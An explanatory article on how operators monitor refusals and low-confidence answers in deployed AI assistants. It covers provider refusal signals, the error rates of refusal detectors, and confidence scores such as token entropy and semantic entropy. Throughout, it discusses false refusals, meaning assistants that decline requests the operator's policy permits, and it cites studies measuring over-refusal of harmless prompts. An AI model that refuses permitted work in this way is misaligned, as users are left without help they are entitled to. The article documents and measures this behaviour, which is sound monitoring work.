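# Live monitoring of refusals and low-confidence answers in deployed AI assistants

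## What operators watch, and why ordinary error monitoring misses it

An AI assistant is a language model running inside a product, such as a bank's help chat, a coding tool or a phone chatbot. The company that runs the assistant, its operator, may have trained the model itself or may rent it from a provider. Either way, the operator can see the traffic and count two kinds of unhelpful response minute by minute. A refusal declines the whole request or the part that matters. A low-confidence answer scores below a cut-off, chosen by the operator, on some measure of how sure the model is. Both occur all day in a healthy service, so operators look for a sudden change in how often they occur. That change may be the only visible sign of a fault, such as a careless edit to the assistant's instructions or a safety filter that has become too strict.

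An assistant that gives 2.88 million responses a day gives 10,000 every five minutes if traffic is even. (Real traffic is heavier by day than at night, but assuming an even flow keeps the arithmetic simple.) If 2% of the responses are refusals, the assistant declines 200 requests every five minutes and 57,600 a day. That 2% is a refusal rate, meaning the number of refusals divided by a stated total (here, all responses) over a stated period (here, five minutes). Dividing the same refusals by users or conversations would give a different figure.

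### The path of one request

When a customer asks a bank's assistant how to dispute a card payment, the question passes through several pieces of software, and nearly all of them can cause a refusal or a vague reply.

Many services first check input for forbidden content using a classifier, a separate model that sorts text into categories. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the classifier the company runs alongside the models it sells through Azure, its cloud service. It grades text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at four levels, from safe to high, and blocks text that reaches the level set for any category.

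The operator's software then places a system prompt in front of the customer's words. This is a standing set of instructions that the customer does not see, such as to answer questions about the bank's products and give no investment advice. The software may then search the bank's own documents for passages on disputed payments and add them to the prompt. The model may also call a tool, for example to look up recent transactions. It then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the text often appears on the customer's screen as it is written. An output check also runs on that text. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, written for developers who build on the company's Claude models, says that a classifier can stop a response before the first word or partway through, and that developers should discard any partial response.

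The last step is a log record. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, from an open-source project that standardises such records, names many of the fields that a record can carry. Putting these together with what the filters report gives roughly this picture:

| Step | What the log can hold | How a fault there usually reaches the user's software |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | Category and severity; whether the check blocked the request | An error code from some providers, a normal response from others |
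| System prompt | The text of the instructions | A normal response |
| Retrieval and tools | The source searched, the tool called, the type of any error | A normal response built on poor material |
| Model | The model requested and the model that answered, token counts, the reason the text ended | A normal response |
| Output check | Category; a stop reason that marks the block | A normal response, empty or cut short |

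OpenTelemetry makes the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's answers opt-in fields because they are likely to contain personal information. An operator who leaves these fields off can still count stop reasons and tokens, but cannot go back and read the answers. This makes some refusals hard to find, because a refusal written as ordinary prose can be recognized only by its wording. One way around this is to evaluate each answer as it is produced and store only the result, which OpenTelemetry can record as a label and a score attached to the response.

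### Why a refusal counts as a success

Engineers have monitored online services for decades and have settled on what to measure. Google's chapter *Monitoring Distributed Systems* names four "golden signals": latency (how long a request takes), traffic, errors, and saturation (how full the system is). Uptime monitoring relies mostly on errors and latency. It detects errors from the status code at the start of every web response. A code of 200 means success, codes in the 400s mean something was wrong with the request, and codes in the 500s mean the server failed.

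Most refusals arrive with HTTP status code 200, which signals success. Anthropic's sample record of a blocked request shows 412 input tokens, no output tokens, an empty answer, and a stop reason of "refusal" in the body of an otherwise successful response. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* states that "Refusals are responses, not errors" and warns that monitoring built only on error rates will miss them. Refused items in bulk jobs likewise come back with the result "succeeded". This is sensible, because Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* reserves errors for requests that the system failed to process, and a system that has read a request and declined it has processed it. But it means that operators who treat the number of successful responses as the number of people helped will overcount.

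A refusal written by the model itself is harder still to spot, because it comes back as ordinary text, as does a vague answer.

Suppose that at noon someone at the bank edits the system prompt, and the edit doubles the refusal rate to 4%. The assistant now declines 400 requests every five minutes. By one o'clock it has turned away 2,400 more than usual, and the error rate has not changed. Response times might improve, since a short refusal takes less time to write than a full answer. Google gives a similar warning about failed requests, which can be served so fast that they lower the average response time. Refusals can also make responses slower. Some operators use fallback, which means sending a blocked request to another, usually less capable, model. The user then waits for both the declined attempt and the second one. A rise or fall in response time is therefore poor evidence about refusals.

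Status codes are also inconsistent. Under Microsoft's filter, a blocked prompt returns a 400 error, while a blocked answer returns 200 with a note that the filter stopped it, so an error chart shows only the blocked prompts. If the filter goes down, requests go through unfiltered and also return 200, and only an error message inside the response shows that filtering failed. The block rate would then drop towards zero, which is a reason to watch for falls as well as rises. Technical failures can also come with a 200. Anthropic's *HTTP errors* notes that when an answer streams word by word, an error can occur after the success code has been sent.

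Google engineers count a success code with the wrong content as an "implicit" error and think that only end-to-end tests can catch it. Classifier refusals are easier to catch because they are marked in the response body, so an operator only has to count the marks. Anthropic recommends recording one event for each refusal and one for each response that a fallback model served, then alerting on the difference, which should approximate the number of unanswered requests. Once a conversation has fallen back, however, Anthropic's system can send its later turns straight to the fallback model for about an hour, with no new refusal, so an operator has to leave those turns out of the count. Otherwise, if 100 requests are refused, the fallback model answers 90 of them, and 30 later turns go directly to it, the operator counts 100 refusals and 120 fallback responses, and the difference no longer shows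 the ten unanswered requests.

Commercial monitoring tools do not necessarily track refusals. Grafana Labs' *How to monitor LLMs in production with Grafana Cloud, OpenLIT, and OpenTelemetry* (2026) uses a customer support bot as its worked example and describes ready-made charts for request volume, latency and cost, with another set for invented facts, bias and toxicity. None of these charts covers refusals, although a user could build one that does.

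### Testing before release and watching afterwards

Developers typically test a model before release by putting a fixed set of questions to it under controlled conditions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, explains why this testing cannot replace monitoring the model in use. Real users bring situations that the tests don't cover, and a model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions. The report separates operational monitoring, which checks whether the infrastructure delivers a steady service, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended. Refusal rates belong to functionality monitoring, and uptime charts to operational monitoring. The report draws on three workshops and 87 papers, so it describes what practitioners find difficult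 rather than measuring it. One gap it lists is how to set baselines and thresholds for functionality.

The variability also explains why an operator watches thousands of responses rather than one. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) treat each response as a single draw from a distribution. They asked a small Gemini model to name the best music album ever in 50 separate sessions with the same settings. It chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* 45 times and *Abbey Road* five times. An operator who saw a single *Abbey Road* answer could not tell whether the model had changed or whether the answer was normal variation.

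Garcia-Lorite and Merino propose storing the distribution as a reference and measuring later behaviour against it. One of their measures is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible outcomes. When the only outcomes are refused and not refused, this distance equals the size of the change in the refusal rate. If refusals rise from 2% to 4%, everything else falls from 98% to 96%, so the distance is ½ × (0.02 + 0.02) = 0.02. Tracking the refusal rate is therefore about the simplest version of their method. The main difference is that they hold the question fixed, while live users' questions change. If more people start asking for things that the assistant ought to decline, the rate rises even though the assistant behaves just as before.

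### The provider's view and the product builder's view

What an operator can see also depends on whether it provides the model or builds a product on it. A provider sees traffic from all its customers, has access to its own classifiers and the workings of its model, and knows when it has changed either, but it may have little idea what a given product is for. The company building on the provider's interface knows its users, its system prompt and its document collection, but it sees much of what happens on the provider's side only as a code or a category name. Rao and colleagues found the same complaint in the literature they reviewed, that each party has only part of the information and that developers often do not know how people use their model unless the customer tells them.

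Providers send builders quite different signals, so a builder who uses several has to convert them into one count. Microsoft supplies a dashboard for each customer's own deployment, with the number of blocked requests, the block rate over time and a breakdown by type of harm. The dashboard covers only the filter's decisions, so it would not show a refusal in the model's own words. Anthropic attaches a policy category and an explanation to each classifier refusal, but the category can be empty, and the explanation's wording changes too often for software to rely on it. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a check for cases where an agent (an assistant that carries out actions) may have misread its instructions. When that check blocks a request before the answer starts to stream, the builder gets a 403 error. A separate alert may follow, but the reason it gives is at most a description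 of a category and is sometimes missing, and OpenAI cautions that the alerts do not form a complete audit history.

The two views also reveal different faults. If the bank is one of 100 equally large customers of the same provider, its noon mistake doubles its own refusal rate but raises the provider's overall rate only from 2% to 2.02%, which nobody would notice. A fault in the provider's classifier is easier for the provider to recognize, because it can see the rate climb for many customers at once, while the bank sees only its own rate and has to wonder whether it caused the rise.

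### Two curves and an alert

A dashboard is a summary display of a service's main measurements, usually a web page. The one for the 2.88-million-response assistant plots shares of responses over time, adding a new point every five minutes. The refusal curve stays near 2%, with 191 refusals in one interval and 207 in the next. A second curve shows the share of low-confidence answers, which depends on the cut-off the operator chose. Each curve has a baseline, the rate expected for that hour and that traffic if nothing has changed. The baseline can vary over time because people may ask different things on a weekday morning than late on a Saturday.

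The operator can draw the same curves for a slice, a part of the traffic watched separately, such as one language, product or model version. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 responses in each interval are in Portuguese, and two of those 100 are refusals. If a fault raises the two refusals to 20, the Portuguese curve rises from 2% to 20%, but the overall curve rises only from 2% to 2.18%, which is small enough to be mistaken for normal variation.

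Google's engineers try to avoid having anyone watch a screen for trouble, so they rely on alerts, which are notifications that the monitoring system sends to a person when measurements meet a rule. An alert may be a ticket for working hours, an email, or a page that wakes an engineer at night. Pages are disruptive, and people who get too many begin to skim or ignore them, so Google wants the rules that trigger them to be simple and to indicate a clear failure. A rule based on the refusal rate can be very simple, but it may not indicate a clear failure, because a jump in refusals might come from a broken filter or from a filter correctly blocking a wave of abuse. Someone has to investigate to find out which.

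The simplest rule would page an engineer whenever the assistant refuses more than 3% of requests in a five-minute interval, or 300 out of 10,000. After the bank's noon edit, that rule would fire at 12:05, when the first full interval closes. By then the assistant would have refused about 200 more requests than usual.

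## What counts as a refusal

A response counts as a refusal if it declines the request or the part of it that matters, whether or not declining was right. If the bank's assistant won't help someone forge a signature, that is a refusal, and so is declining to help a customer dispute a card payment. Only the second is a false refusal, because the operator's own policy allows the request. Telling the two apart requires judging each request, so it is easier to count every refusal first and look for false ones when the count changes.

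The accuracy of the count depends on where the refusals come from. Refusals from a safety classifier carry a label, but an operator usually has to identify the model's own refusals by their wording. The methods for doing this misclassify enough responses to distort the count plotted on the dashboard.

### Refusals that arrive with a label

When a separate safety model stops the request or the answer, the result is a classifier block. Providers mark these blocks in different ways, and some related events look similar in the log:

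| What happened | What comes back | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier block at Anthropic | Success code, stop reason `refusal`, and a policy category or null | Refusal |
| Classifier block at OpenAI | An incomplete response with the reason `content_filter` | Refusal |
| Fallback at Anthropic | The name of the model that answered and a `fallback_message` entry in the usage record | Answered, with a separate tally |
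| Refusal in the model's own words | Ordinary text at Anthropic; text or a separate refusal part at OpenAI | Refusal, once the operator has found it |
| Rejected input at Anthropic | A 400 error | Error, unless the content was the reason |
| Access withdrawn at OpenAI | An error with the code `cyber_policy` | Refusal, on a separate curve |

The stop reason records why the text ended. Anthropic uses `end_turn` when the model has finished and `max_tokens` when the answer has hit its length limit. An answer cut off by the limit is incomplete but not a refusal. An empty answer isn't necessarily a refusal either. Claude sometimes returns nothing with the stop reason `end_turn`, typically after a tool returns its result and the model treats its turn as over. Software should therefore check the stop reason, not whether there is any text.

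The policy category records which of five areas triggered the classifier: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, requests for the model's internal reasoning, and a general category for other harms. The category can be empty, so adding up only the refusals with a named category gives too low a total. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for a refusal that arrives before any output only in the three categories where it measures few false positives. Those three exclude cyber harm and general harms, which suggests that a jump in refusals in either area is worth checking early for harmless requests.

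A monitor can look for blocked OpenAI responses in more than one place. OpenAI marks some responses as incomplete. It may also hold back a streamed answer from a user who seems to be breaking its policies while it runs extra checks, and if a check fails, no text appears. OpenAI's safety alerts are a poor basis for a count because they are incomplete and the field `request_paused` shows only that OpenAI registered a block, not that the response stopped.

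Software between the provider and the operator can change the labels again. Inspect, a model-testing tool from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports Anthropic's `refusal` as `content_filter`, according to its documentation page *Fallbacks*. An operator who collects records from several tools has to map their different names for a refusal onto one.

Fallbacks, where a second model answers a request that a classifier blocked, should be counted separately from refusals because the user still got an answer. Without a separate count, the refusal rate could hide a large change. If a classifier began blocking twice as many requests and the second model answered nearly all of them, the refusal rate would hardly move, but twice as many users would get a weaker model. The same block can also count as a fallback in one product and a refusal in another. According to Anthropic, Claude's own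 apps switch to another model automatically, but companies building on the interface have to opt in.

Fallback can also fail if the second model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit. The interface then returns the original refusal and names a model to try directly. These responses count as refusals because the user has no answer. But a capacity shortage can increase their number even when the classifier's behavior hasn't changed, so it helps to record whether the field naming that model is filled in.

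Anthropic returns a 400 error both for requests that fail its input checks and for those that fail copyright validation. A request rejected for its content is a refusal, whatever the status code, but a badly formed request is a software error and should stay out of the refusal rate. OpenAI can also temporarily revoke access to certain models after suspicious cybersecurity activity. If the operator sends a separate identifier for each user, the revocation may affect only one person. Without identifiers, it may cover the whole organisation, and every request to those models then fails. Plotting these failures with ordinary refusals would make it look as if the assistant had suddenly become cautious about everything.

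### Refusals in the model's own words

A refusal written by the model usually has no label because no separate part of the system decided to refuse. The model generates a sentence such as "I can't help with that" the same way it generates an answer. The stop reason correctly shows that the model finished its turn, but not that it refused.

OpenAI is a partial exception because its response format allows a message to contain either ordinary text or a refusal part, which *Class ResponseOutputRefusal* describes as "the refusal explanation from the model". An operator can count refusal parts directly, but before relying on that count, it should read some ordinary text answers to check whether they contain unmarked refusals.

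For text without a mark, the operator first has to decide what counts as a refusal, and people disagree about this. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), three of the researchers labelled responses to 450 prompts, and all three agreed on only 401. Many of the rest were neither clear refusals nor clear answers.

One of the disputed prompts asked how to annihilate bed bugs. The model said that, as an AI, it couldn't give specific pest control advice, but then offered general information. A workable rule is to count partial help as a refusal if the user didn't get the part they needed. Suppose a bank customer asks how to dispute a payment and whether they will get the money back. An assistant that explains the procedure but won't predict the outcome has answered, while one that only gives a phone number has refused.

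Answering a safer question than the one the user asked is also a refusal under the same rule. If the customer asks which shares to buy and gets a paragraph on spreading risk, the assistant has declined the request. This isn't a false refusal, because the bank's instructions forbid investment advice.

Clarifying questions should usually not count as refusals. In Joad and colleagues' study, a model that was asked where to take a friend for dinner responded by asking what food the friend liked, which is a reasonable step towards an answer. The operator can tally such questions separately and count a refusal only if the user replies and the assistant still won't proceed. Correcting a false premise is also an answer when the question has no other. In another disputed case, the model was asked why black olives are so much weaker than men, and it objected to the comparison.

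If the assistant tries to answer but ends up saying "I don't know", the response counts as a low-confidence answer. If it says that it cannot open the customer's transactions, it has declined the task, and that is a refusal even though the reason has nothing to do with safety. Joad and colleagues include several such cases in their wider category of non-compliance, among them requests that need an ability the model lacks. It helps to record the reason for each refusal, because a broken account-lookup tool would produce a burst of "I can't access that" responses without changing the number of refusals on safety grounds.

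### Refusals inside long tasks

An agent may call a model dozens of times to complete one job, so the refusal rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured per call or per task. If each call has a 1% chance of a refusal and the calls are independent, a task of 20 calls has a 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% chance of including at least one. The agent may recover from a refusal, so counting all of these tasks as refused would exaggerate the problem.

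A count of refused calls is a poor measure of how many users went without help. Retries inflate the count. One of Inspect's ready-made agents retries a refusal three times by default, so a step that the model keeps declining adds four refusals. Agents may also pass work to subagents, which can each receive refusals too.

The simplest solution is to track two rates. The first is the share of all calls that are refused, which helps engineers notice a change in the model or its filter. The second is the share of all tasks that end without a result because of a refusal, which is closer to what users experience.

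The second rate can be measured only if the agent software reports refusals. By default, Inspect treats a refusal like any other output and scores the task, usually as zero. UK AISI warns that this score is indistinguishable from a genuine failure. An optional setting raises an error that identifies the refusal instead. Refusals can also be missed in Anthropic's hosted agent service, because a refused turn can have `end_turn` as its stop reason. Anthropic advises checking a second field as well.

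### Keyword lists, trained classifiers and model judges

Operators can search responses for phrases such as "I cannot", "I must decline" and "I'm not comfortable", and count any response containing one of them as a refusal. This takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. They can also use a trained classifier, which is a model that has learned from responses labelled by people, or a model judge, which is a language model instructed to read the response and decide whether it declines the request. These last two categories overlap, because some judges are language models with extra training for this one task.

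In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) describe the choice from an operator's side. Their team at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, tested two public-facing chatbots whose responses differed notably because they were set up differently. Model judges worked best, and a single judge could handle both chatbots. The team warns that publicly available classifiers, trained on general data, may miss the way a particular product refuses. But judges cost more to run. Judging every response from the example assistant would add 2.88 million model calls a day, so an operator might judge only a sample.

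A classifier that checks for harmful content is the wrong tool for counting refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) measured how often versions of Google's Gemma model refused harmless questions. On one version, phrase matching put the rate at 36.0%, while the content classifier Llama Guard 3 put it at 0.0%. The classifier was working correctly, because a polite refusal of a harmless question contains nothing harmful. An operator who reused such a filter to monitor refusals would get a reassuring curve that doesn't show how often the assistant refuses.

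Two studies from 2026 compared refusal detectors with human labels. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studied how language models respond to requests to design toxins. To check the study's detector, two people labelled each of 200 responses from 32 models. They agreed on 90.5% and settled the rest by discussion, which gave 94 refusals and 106 non-refusals. A list of 31 phrases found only 53 of the refusals (56.4%), and missed the other 41 mostly because they used indirect language. It correctly classified 102 of the other responses as non-refusals (96.2%).

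The SORRY-Bench judge, a small language model trained on human judgements about refusals, correctly identified 92.6% of the refusals but only 87.7% of the non-refusals. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose OpenAI model, correctly identified 89.4% of the refusals and 98.1% of the non-refusals. Quan and colleagues still chose the SORRY-Bench judge for their main study because it could run on one graphics processor at negligible cost, whereas GPT-4o would have needed a paid call for each of about 20,000 responses.

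Keyword matching did much better in a comparison by Joad and colleagues, who used XSTest, a set of prompts that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound similar. On the 401 responses that all three people labelled the same way, a phrase list agreed with the human label 90.0% of the time, and WildGuard, a model trained to recognise refusals among other things, agreed 96.3% of the time. On all 450 responses, using the majority label, WildGuard's agreement fell to 89.5%. It tended to label clarifying questions and partial help as refusals, so an operator who doesn't want to count those can't use its labels unchanged.

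Part of the gap between the studies arises because they report different measures. The 90.0% is agreement over all the responses, and the comparable figure for Quan and colleagues' phrase list is 77.5%, not 56.4%. Joad and colleagues also left out the disputed cases, while Quan and colleagues resolved theirs and kept them. The phrase lists may differ too, and a sample spread over 32 models probably contains more ways of refusing. Readers can't work out from either study how much each of these differences contributes.

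Overall agreement is a poor guide to live monitoring because most live responses are not refusals. If 2% of responses are refusals, software that never reported a refusal would be right 98% of the time. Quan and colleagues' phrase list would be right less often, about 0.02 × 56.4% + 0.98 × 96.2% = 95.4% of the time, even though it would catch 56.4% of the refusals.

### How detector errors change the rate

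An operator therefore needs two figures for a detector. Sensitivity is the share of real refusals that it finds, and specificity is the share of non-refusals that it correctly clears. If *p* is the true refusal rate, then:

observed rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

The first term is the refusals the detector finds, and the second is the ordinary answers it flags by mistake. For the assistant with 10,000 responses every five minutes, a true rate of 2% means 200 refusals and 9,800 other responses. We assume for now that all the refusals are in the model's own words. The phrase list finds 56.4% of the 200, or about 113, and wrongly flags 3.8% of the 9,800, or about 372. The dashboard shows 485 refusals, a rate of 4.85%, but more than three-quarters of them are not refusals.

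After the bank's noon edit, the true rate is 4%. The list finds about 226 refusals and wrongly flags about 365 other responses, for a total of about 590, or 5.90%. The measured rate has therefore risen by only about a fifth, although the true rate has doubled. The 3% alert rule from the previous section would not help here, because it would have been firing all morning.

| Detector | Refusals found | Non-refusals cleared | Rate shown when the truth is 2% | Rate shown when the truth is 4% |
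|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 56.4% | 96.2% | 4.85% | 5.90% |
| SORRY-Bench judge | 92.6% | 87.7% | 13.91% | 15.51% |
| GPT-4o | 89.4% | 98.1% | 3.65% | 5.40% |

The SORRY-Bench judge finds the most refusals, but it also gives the highest baseline refusal rate because it wrongly flags about one in eight ordinary answers, and nearly all answers are ordinary. When refusals are rare, a small loss of specificity raises the observed rate more than a large gain in sensitivity does.

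If the operator knows both figures, it can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests:

*p* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With an observed rate of 5.90%, this gives (0.059 + 0.962 − 1) ÷ (0.564 + 0.962 − 1) = 0.021 ÷ 0.526, or 4%.

The result is fragile because the phrase list's specificity is estimated from 106 responses, four of which the list wrongly flagged. The corrected rate would be about 7.4% if the list had wrongly flagged two and about 0.5% if it had wrongly flagged six.

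The corrected change in the rate depends much less on the exact number of wrongly flagged responses than the corrected level does. To correct a change, the operator divides it by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so the observed rise of 1.05 percentage points becomes 1.05 ÷ 0.526 = 2.0 points. With two or six wrongly flagged responses instead of four, the corrected rise would be 1.9 or 2.1 points. This helps operators who are watching for a jump, as long as the detector's error rates stay the same.

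A refusal detector will not perform the same on ordinary traffic as on test prompts. The responses that Quan and colleagues labelled were about toxins, and nearly half were refusals. A phrase list could wrongly flag a bank's assistant for writing "I'm sorry to hear your card was stolen" or for drafting a letter that contains "I cannot attend". The bank's traffic also includes other kinds of refusal. Goh and colleagues advise testing the detector against human labels, and for monitoring those labels need to come from the operator's own traffic.

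A plain random sample is inefficient, because 1,000 responses would contain only about 20 refusals. The operator can instead label some responses that the detector flagged and some that it didn't, then weight each group by its share of the traffic. The number of missed refusals is still hard to estimate, because in the phrase-list example fewer than one in 100 unflagged responses is a refusal.

Classifier blocks are already marked, so it makes sense to run the detector only on unmarked responses and to plot the two kinds of refusal separately. Otherwise, the detector's errors would distort the count of classifier blocks, which could be exact.

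### When a new model phrases things differently

The detector's errors can change when the operator switches to a new model. Suppose the old model usually wrote "I cannot help with that", while the new one prefers "Your branch would be the best place to ask". If the phrase list's sensitivity falls from 56.4% to 30% just as the true refusal rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the observed rate is 0.30 × 4% + 0.038 × 96% = 4.85%, the same as before. The curve stays flat even though the assistant is turning away 200 more customers every five minutes.

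The dashboard can just as easily rise when the true refusal rate hasn't changed. If the new model opens more of its helpful answers with a sympathetic "I'm sorry", the list might wrongly flag 4.8% of ordinary answers, up from 3.8%. With the true rate still at 2%, the dashboard would climb to 5.83%, almost exactly what it showed when the true rate doubled.

The figures above are invented, but there is evidence that a model's way of refusing can change while its willingness to refuse does not. Joad and colleagues altered the internal activity of a Gemma model as it responded to 50 harmful prompts. In one test, the model still refused almost every prompt, but the number of responses that gave inability as the reason rose from 6 to 26. When asked about human taxidermy, it originally objected on ethical and legal grounds, but after the change it said that an AI cannot act in the real world. A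 new release is a less artificial change and may alter the wording of refusals less or more than this did.

Nguyen and colleagues found the same problem in a version of Gemma not yet trained to follow instructions. Phrase matching gave a refusal rate of 0.4%, compared with 3.2% for Llama Guard, although it had detected far more refusals than Llama Guard on another version. They attribute the lower rate to this version's lack of stock refusal phrases.

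Model judges depend less on particular phrases, but if the operator rents the judge and its provider updates it, the observed refusal rate can change even when the assistant hasn't. The operator can avoid this by fixing the judge's version where the provider allows it. Before changing the assistant or the judge, the operator can label a few hundred responses from the old and new set-ups and recalculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each.

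## What counts as a low-confidence answer

An operator can usually tell from reading a response whether it declines the request, but not whether it is likely to be right, because a guess and a well-founded answer can have the same wording. Monitoring for low-confidence answers therefore requires a confidence score for each answer.

A confidence score can come from the probabilities the model gave to its own words, the agreement among several answers to the same question, a number the model writes when asked how sure it is, or a separate system that examines the answer. People call all four "confidence", but they measure different things, so an answer can score high on one and low on another.

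### Calibration and discrimination

A score between 0 and 1 is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. Of 1,000 answers that score 0.8, about 800 should be correct. The expected calibration error measures how far scores fall short of this. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into bands by score, take the gap in each band between the average score and the share correct, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers. If 600 answers score 0.9 and 85% of them are correct, while 400 score 0.6 and 40% are correct, the error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each answer's score and its outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer that scores 0.9 has a squared difference of 0.01 if it is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong.

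Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.4, there are six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

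A score can be well calibrated without having a high AUROC, and vice versa. If 90% of answers are correct and every answer scores 0.9, calibration is perfect, but the AUROC is 0.5 and no cut-off can separate correct answers from incorrect ones. If a calibrated score has a high AUROC, halving every value would ruin the calibration and leave the AUROC unchanged.

### Token probabilities

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software picks one. Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant how long they have to dispute a payment, and the answer is "Within 60 days":

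| Token | Its probability | Alternatives | Log-probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within | 0.90 | "You" 0.10 | −0.105 | 0.325 |
| 60 | 0.50 | "90" 0.30, "30" 0.20 | −0.693 | 1.030 |
| days | 0.98 | "calendar" 0.02 | −0.020 | 0.098 |
| Mean | | | −0.273 | 0.484 |

The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the chosen token's probability, so it is 0 when that probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely. Converting the mean back to a probability gives e^−0.273 = 0.76, a kind of average probability per token. *LogitScope* (Ahmed, Ong and DeLuca, 2026), an open-source tool for this kind of analysis, also calculates perplexity, which is the inverse of that average and equals 1.31 here.

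Entropy takes the alternatives into account as well:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

The sum includes every token that could have come next. If "90" had been the only alternative to "60", with a probability of 0.50, the log-probability of "60" would have been the same. But the entropy at that step would have fallen from 1.030 to 0.693, because the probability would have been split between two numbers instead of three.

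These measures reflect how predictable the text is, which is only loosely related to whether it is true. When Ahmed and colleagues reversed the word order in the opening of the US Declaration of Independence, the mean entropy in a very small model rose from 1.70 to 6.33. A false statement in ordinary English does not necessarily cause a similar rise.

A long answer can also hide a doubtful fact. If the three tokens above sit in a 100-token reply where the other 97 tokens each have a probability of 0.99, the average probability per token rises from 0.76 to 0.98, even though the model is just as unsure about the number of days. Huang, Datla and colleagues (2025) built a confidence score for support staff at the bank Capital One. Their paper, *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence*, notes that token-based methods do well on short factual questions but poorly on answers several sentences long.

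Using the highest entropy in the answer, or the total, avoids some of this dilution, but no summary works best everywhere. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) compared 17 summaries on mathematics and science questions. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B on one set of mathematics problems, total entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.91, while the average log-probability scored 0.41, which is worse than chance. On everyday chat requests, where quality is a matter of judgement, total entropy hardly tracked quality for another model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Mini, but mean entropy tracked it closely.

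Token probabilities take almost no extra computation because the model calculates them anyway, but storing them all would take a lot of space. At 200 tokens per answer and 20 alternatives per token, the assistant with 2.88 million responses a day would generate 11.5 billion numbers daily, so it makes sense to calculate a few summaries immediately and discard the raw probabilities. Keeping only the top 20 alternatives does little harm. In Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's tests on Phi-3.5-Mini, using the whole vocabulary instead typically changed the AUROC by about 0.002.

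Getting log-probabilities at all is the harder problem. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request them only when reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model works through a problem before answering, is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so developers cannot get log-probabilities from them. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models run on Claude ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that field empty in responses.

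Google added log-probabilities to Gemini and soon withdrew them from newer models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them in July 2025 for Gemini models on Google's cloud platform. Later, a developer reported in the Google developer forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests that had worked until that day now returned a 400 error. J_Kvt asked on the same forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, whether this was a bug, and someone replied that it was intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". A dashboard built on log-probabilities could therefore lose its low-confidence curve from one day to the next.

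Log-probabilities can also be missing for only some answers. In *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer found the field empty only for requests with longer prompts, and a reply confirmed that empty values are expected behaviour. An operator should count these answers as unscored, because treating them as confident or unconfident would shift the curve whenever prompts became longer.

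Operators that run an open model on their own machines have none of these difficulties, and providers can see their own models' probabilities regardless of what they show customers. The companies that need another way to score confidence are mainly those renting access to the strongest models.

### Agreement among repeated answers

If the operator asks the model the same question ten times and gets "60 days" six times, "90 days" three times and "30 days" once, the agreement is 6/10 = 0.6. This measure works when answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters. With ordinary prose, it would count "You have 60 days" and "The limit is sixty days" as different answers, although they mean the same thing.

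Semantic entropy solves this by comparing meanings. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and it became widely known in 2024 through a paper in *Nature* on detecting invented answers. It takes four steps:

1. Generate several answers to the same question, with enough randomness for them to differ.
2. Ask a second model, for each pair of answers, whether the first implies the second and the second implies the first. If both are true, put the two answers in the same group.
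3. Give each group a probability. The simplest choice is its share of the answers, although operators with access to token probabilities can add up the probabilities of the answers in the group.
4. Calculate the entropy of the groups with the formula used above for tokens.

If ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one by meaning, their semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten meant the same thing, however they were worded, and ln 10 = 2.30 if each meant something different.

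The method needs only text, so it works with any commercial model, but it is expensive. Ten answers cost about ten times as much as one, and comparing every pair in both directions takes 90 checks. Anthropic's compatibility interface returns exactly one answer per request, so the nine extra answers take nine more requests. An operator would probably test a small sample after the fact. Sampling 1% of the example assistant's traffic would mean 28,800 questions and 259,200 extra answers a day, not counting the comparisons. If the assistant can move money or send messages, the operator also has to disable those tools while generating the extra answers.

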